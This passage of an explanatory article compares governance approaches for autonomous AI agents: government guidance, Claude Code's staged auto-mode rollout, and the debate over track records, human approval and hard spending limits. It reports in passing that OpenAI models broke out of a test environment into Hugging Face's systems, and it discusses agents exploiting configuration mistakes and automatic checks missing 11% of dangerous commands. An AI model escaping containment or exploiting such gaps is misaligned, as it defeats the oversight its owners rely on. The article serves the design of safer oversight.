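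In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. It recommends starting with lower-risk uses and increasing autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures mature.

Singapore's framework gives more practical detail. The government launched it at Davos on 22 January, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA published an expanded version in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale. It asks organisations to assess the risk and restrict the agent's tools and access, then gradually widen use by controlling who uses the agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach. A model update or a change in autonomy may require a full governance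 review. IMDA advises against leaving OpenClaw unsupervised for long periods.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still developing its standards for AI agents. In February it launched a standards programme covering interoperability, identity and security, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). In October it published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), part of a series on verifying agents' identities and permissions.

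The practices from NIST, NSA and CISA also date from October. They are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may apply to companies that use such agents. They include giving agents only the access they need, being able to block or shut them down quickly, and assuming that they will frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes. That assumption is a good reason to test a limit instead of trusting the settings page.

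Neither the joint guidance nor Singapore's framework sets a required number of runs or an acceptable failure rate for giving an agent more autonomy. This is understandable, because the right thresholds depend on how much harm a failure would do. But without them, owners can call almost any rollout gradual, so they should write down their own thresholds before the first run.

### How Claude Code's automatic check reached its users

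Anthropic released auto mode, Claude Code's automatic action check, in stages. It offered the check as an option in March 2026 and made it the default for individual and team plans in August. It scheduled other apps to follow from late October and enterprise customers after that.

Starting with volunteers gave Anthropic several months of evidence from real sessions before it changed anyone's default. But this evidence is weaker for other users, because people who choose a new mode have usually read something about it, whereas a new default also reaches people who don't know that the old prompts are gone. Leaving enterprises until later seems sensible, since their agents may have access to more valuable systems and their administrators need time to set rules.

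Vorwerck reports that Claude also works nine times longer between human interruptions under the new default than under the previous one. This doesn't show that the longer runs succeed as often.

An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 p.m. The agent worked until 5 a.m., and the engineer found three pull requests in the morning. A run this long is less risky than it sounds, because someone still has to merge the changes.

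Some satisfied users added their own limits instead of leaving every decision to the check. Nuro's engineers block the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and everything in it. The platform engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for an article promoting the feature, so they may not be typical.

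### The dispute over how to grant autonomy

Rabanser, Kapoor and three colleagues sent Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) to NIST. It argues that agents should earn autonomy through their record, and proposes that they meet thresholds for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety before they leave the sandbox. The thresholds would depend on the work, so an agent that handles financial transactions would need higher scores for consistency and safety than an internal research assistant. Owners would also repeat the evaluation regularly, because a newer model isn't always more reliable.

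The best argument for this view is that a capable model can still be unreliable, and only measurement shows how well an agent does a particular job. The replay showed that the invoice agent misread credit notes, which no general benchmark would have revealed. But a record of realistic length can't rule out a rare disaster, and it does little to protect against an attacker who appears later. The Princeton researchers recognise that a record isn't enough, and call rollback and undo mechanisms especially critical where no person reviews the agent's actions.

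Others, including the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, think a person should approve high-impact actions however good the agent's record is. A person may have information the agent lacks, such as that a supplier phoned yesterday to dispute a bill. Someone also has to answer for the decision, and approval makes clear who that is.

Human approval works only if the person considers each request. A bookkeeper has time to read the invoices when approving three large payments a day, but probably not when answering 200 prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted among their permission prompts. IMDA warns that people tend to over-trust an automated system that has performed reliably, so a long clean record can make human approval less effective. It recommends tracking how quickly reviewers respond and how often they reject or change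 a proposal.

Supporters of automatic checks therefore compare them with what reviewers do in practice. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the planted commands, and it isn't subject to fatigue. Supporters argue that if people already approve prompts without reading them, keeping the prompts while a record builds up adds little safety, so owners should widen autonomy now, at least for coding.

But the check still missed 11% of plainly dangerous commands, which is too many for actions that could ruin a company. One way to combine automated checks with human review is a system that a Nuro engineer built before auto mode existed. In Vorwerck's account, a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. For an agent that takes 200 actions a night, that would leave about 20 for someone to review overnight.

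The remaining view is that limiting damage matters more than any track record. IMDA prefers limits built into the system to instructions in a prompt, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". A $200 payment limit works the same way whether the agent misreads an invoice, gets worse after an update or follows an attacker's instructions. The owner can set one without estimating a failure rate or waiting months for evidence.

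Limits cover only the kinds of damage that somebody thought of, and the code that enforces them can have faults. An agent can also stay within its limits and make a small mistake every day, so the owner still needs a record of its work to tell whether the agent is worth using at all.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the owner can cap the loss. This is easy for small payments, so spending limits provide most of the protection, and the owner can use the agent's record to decide how far to raise them. The loss from a confidential email or a change to a live system may have no cap. A person should approve those actions, because neither 300 clean runs nor a check that misses one dangerous command in ten is good enough. Automatic checks are most useful for the many reversible actions that nobody would read carefully anyway. Using them there leaves people with few enough approvals to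 take each one seriously.
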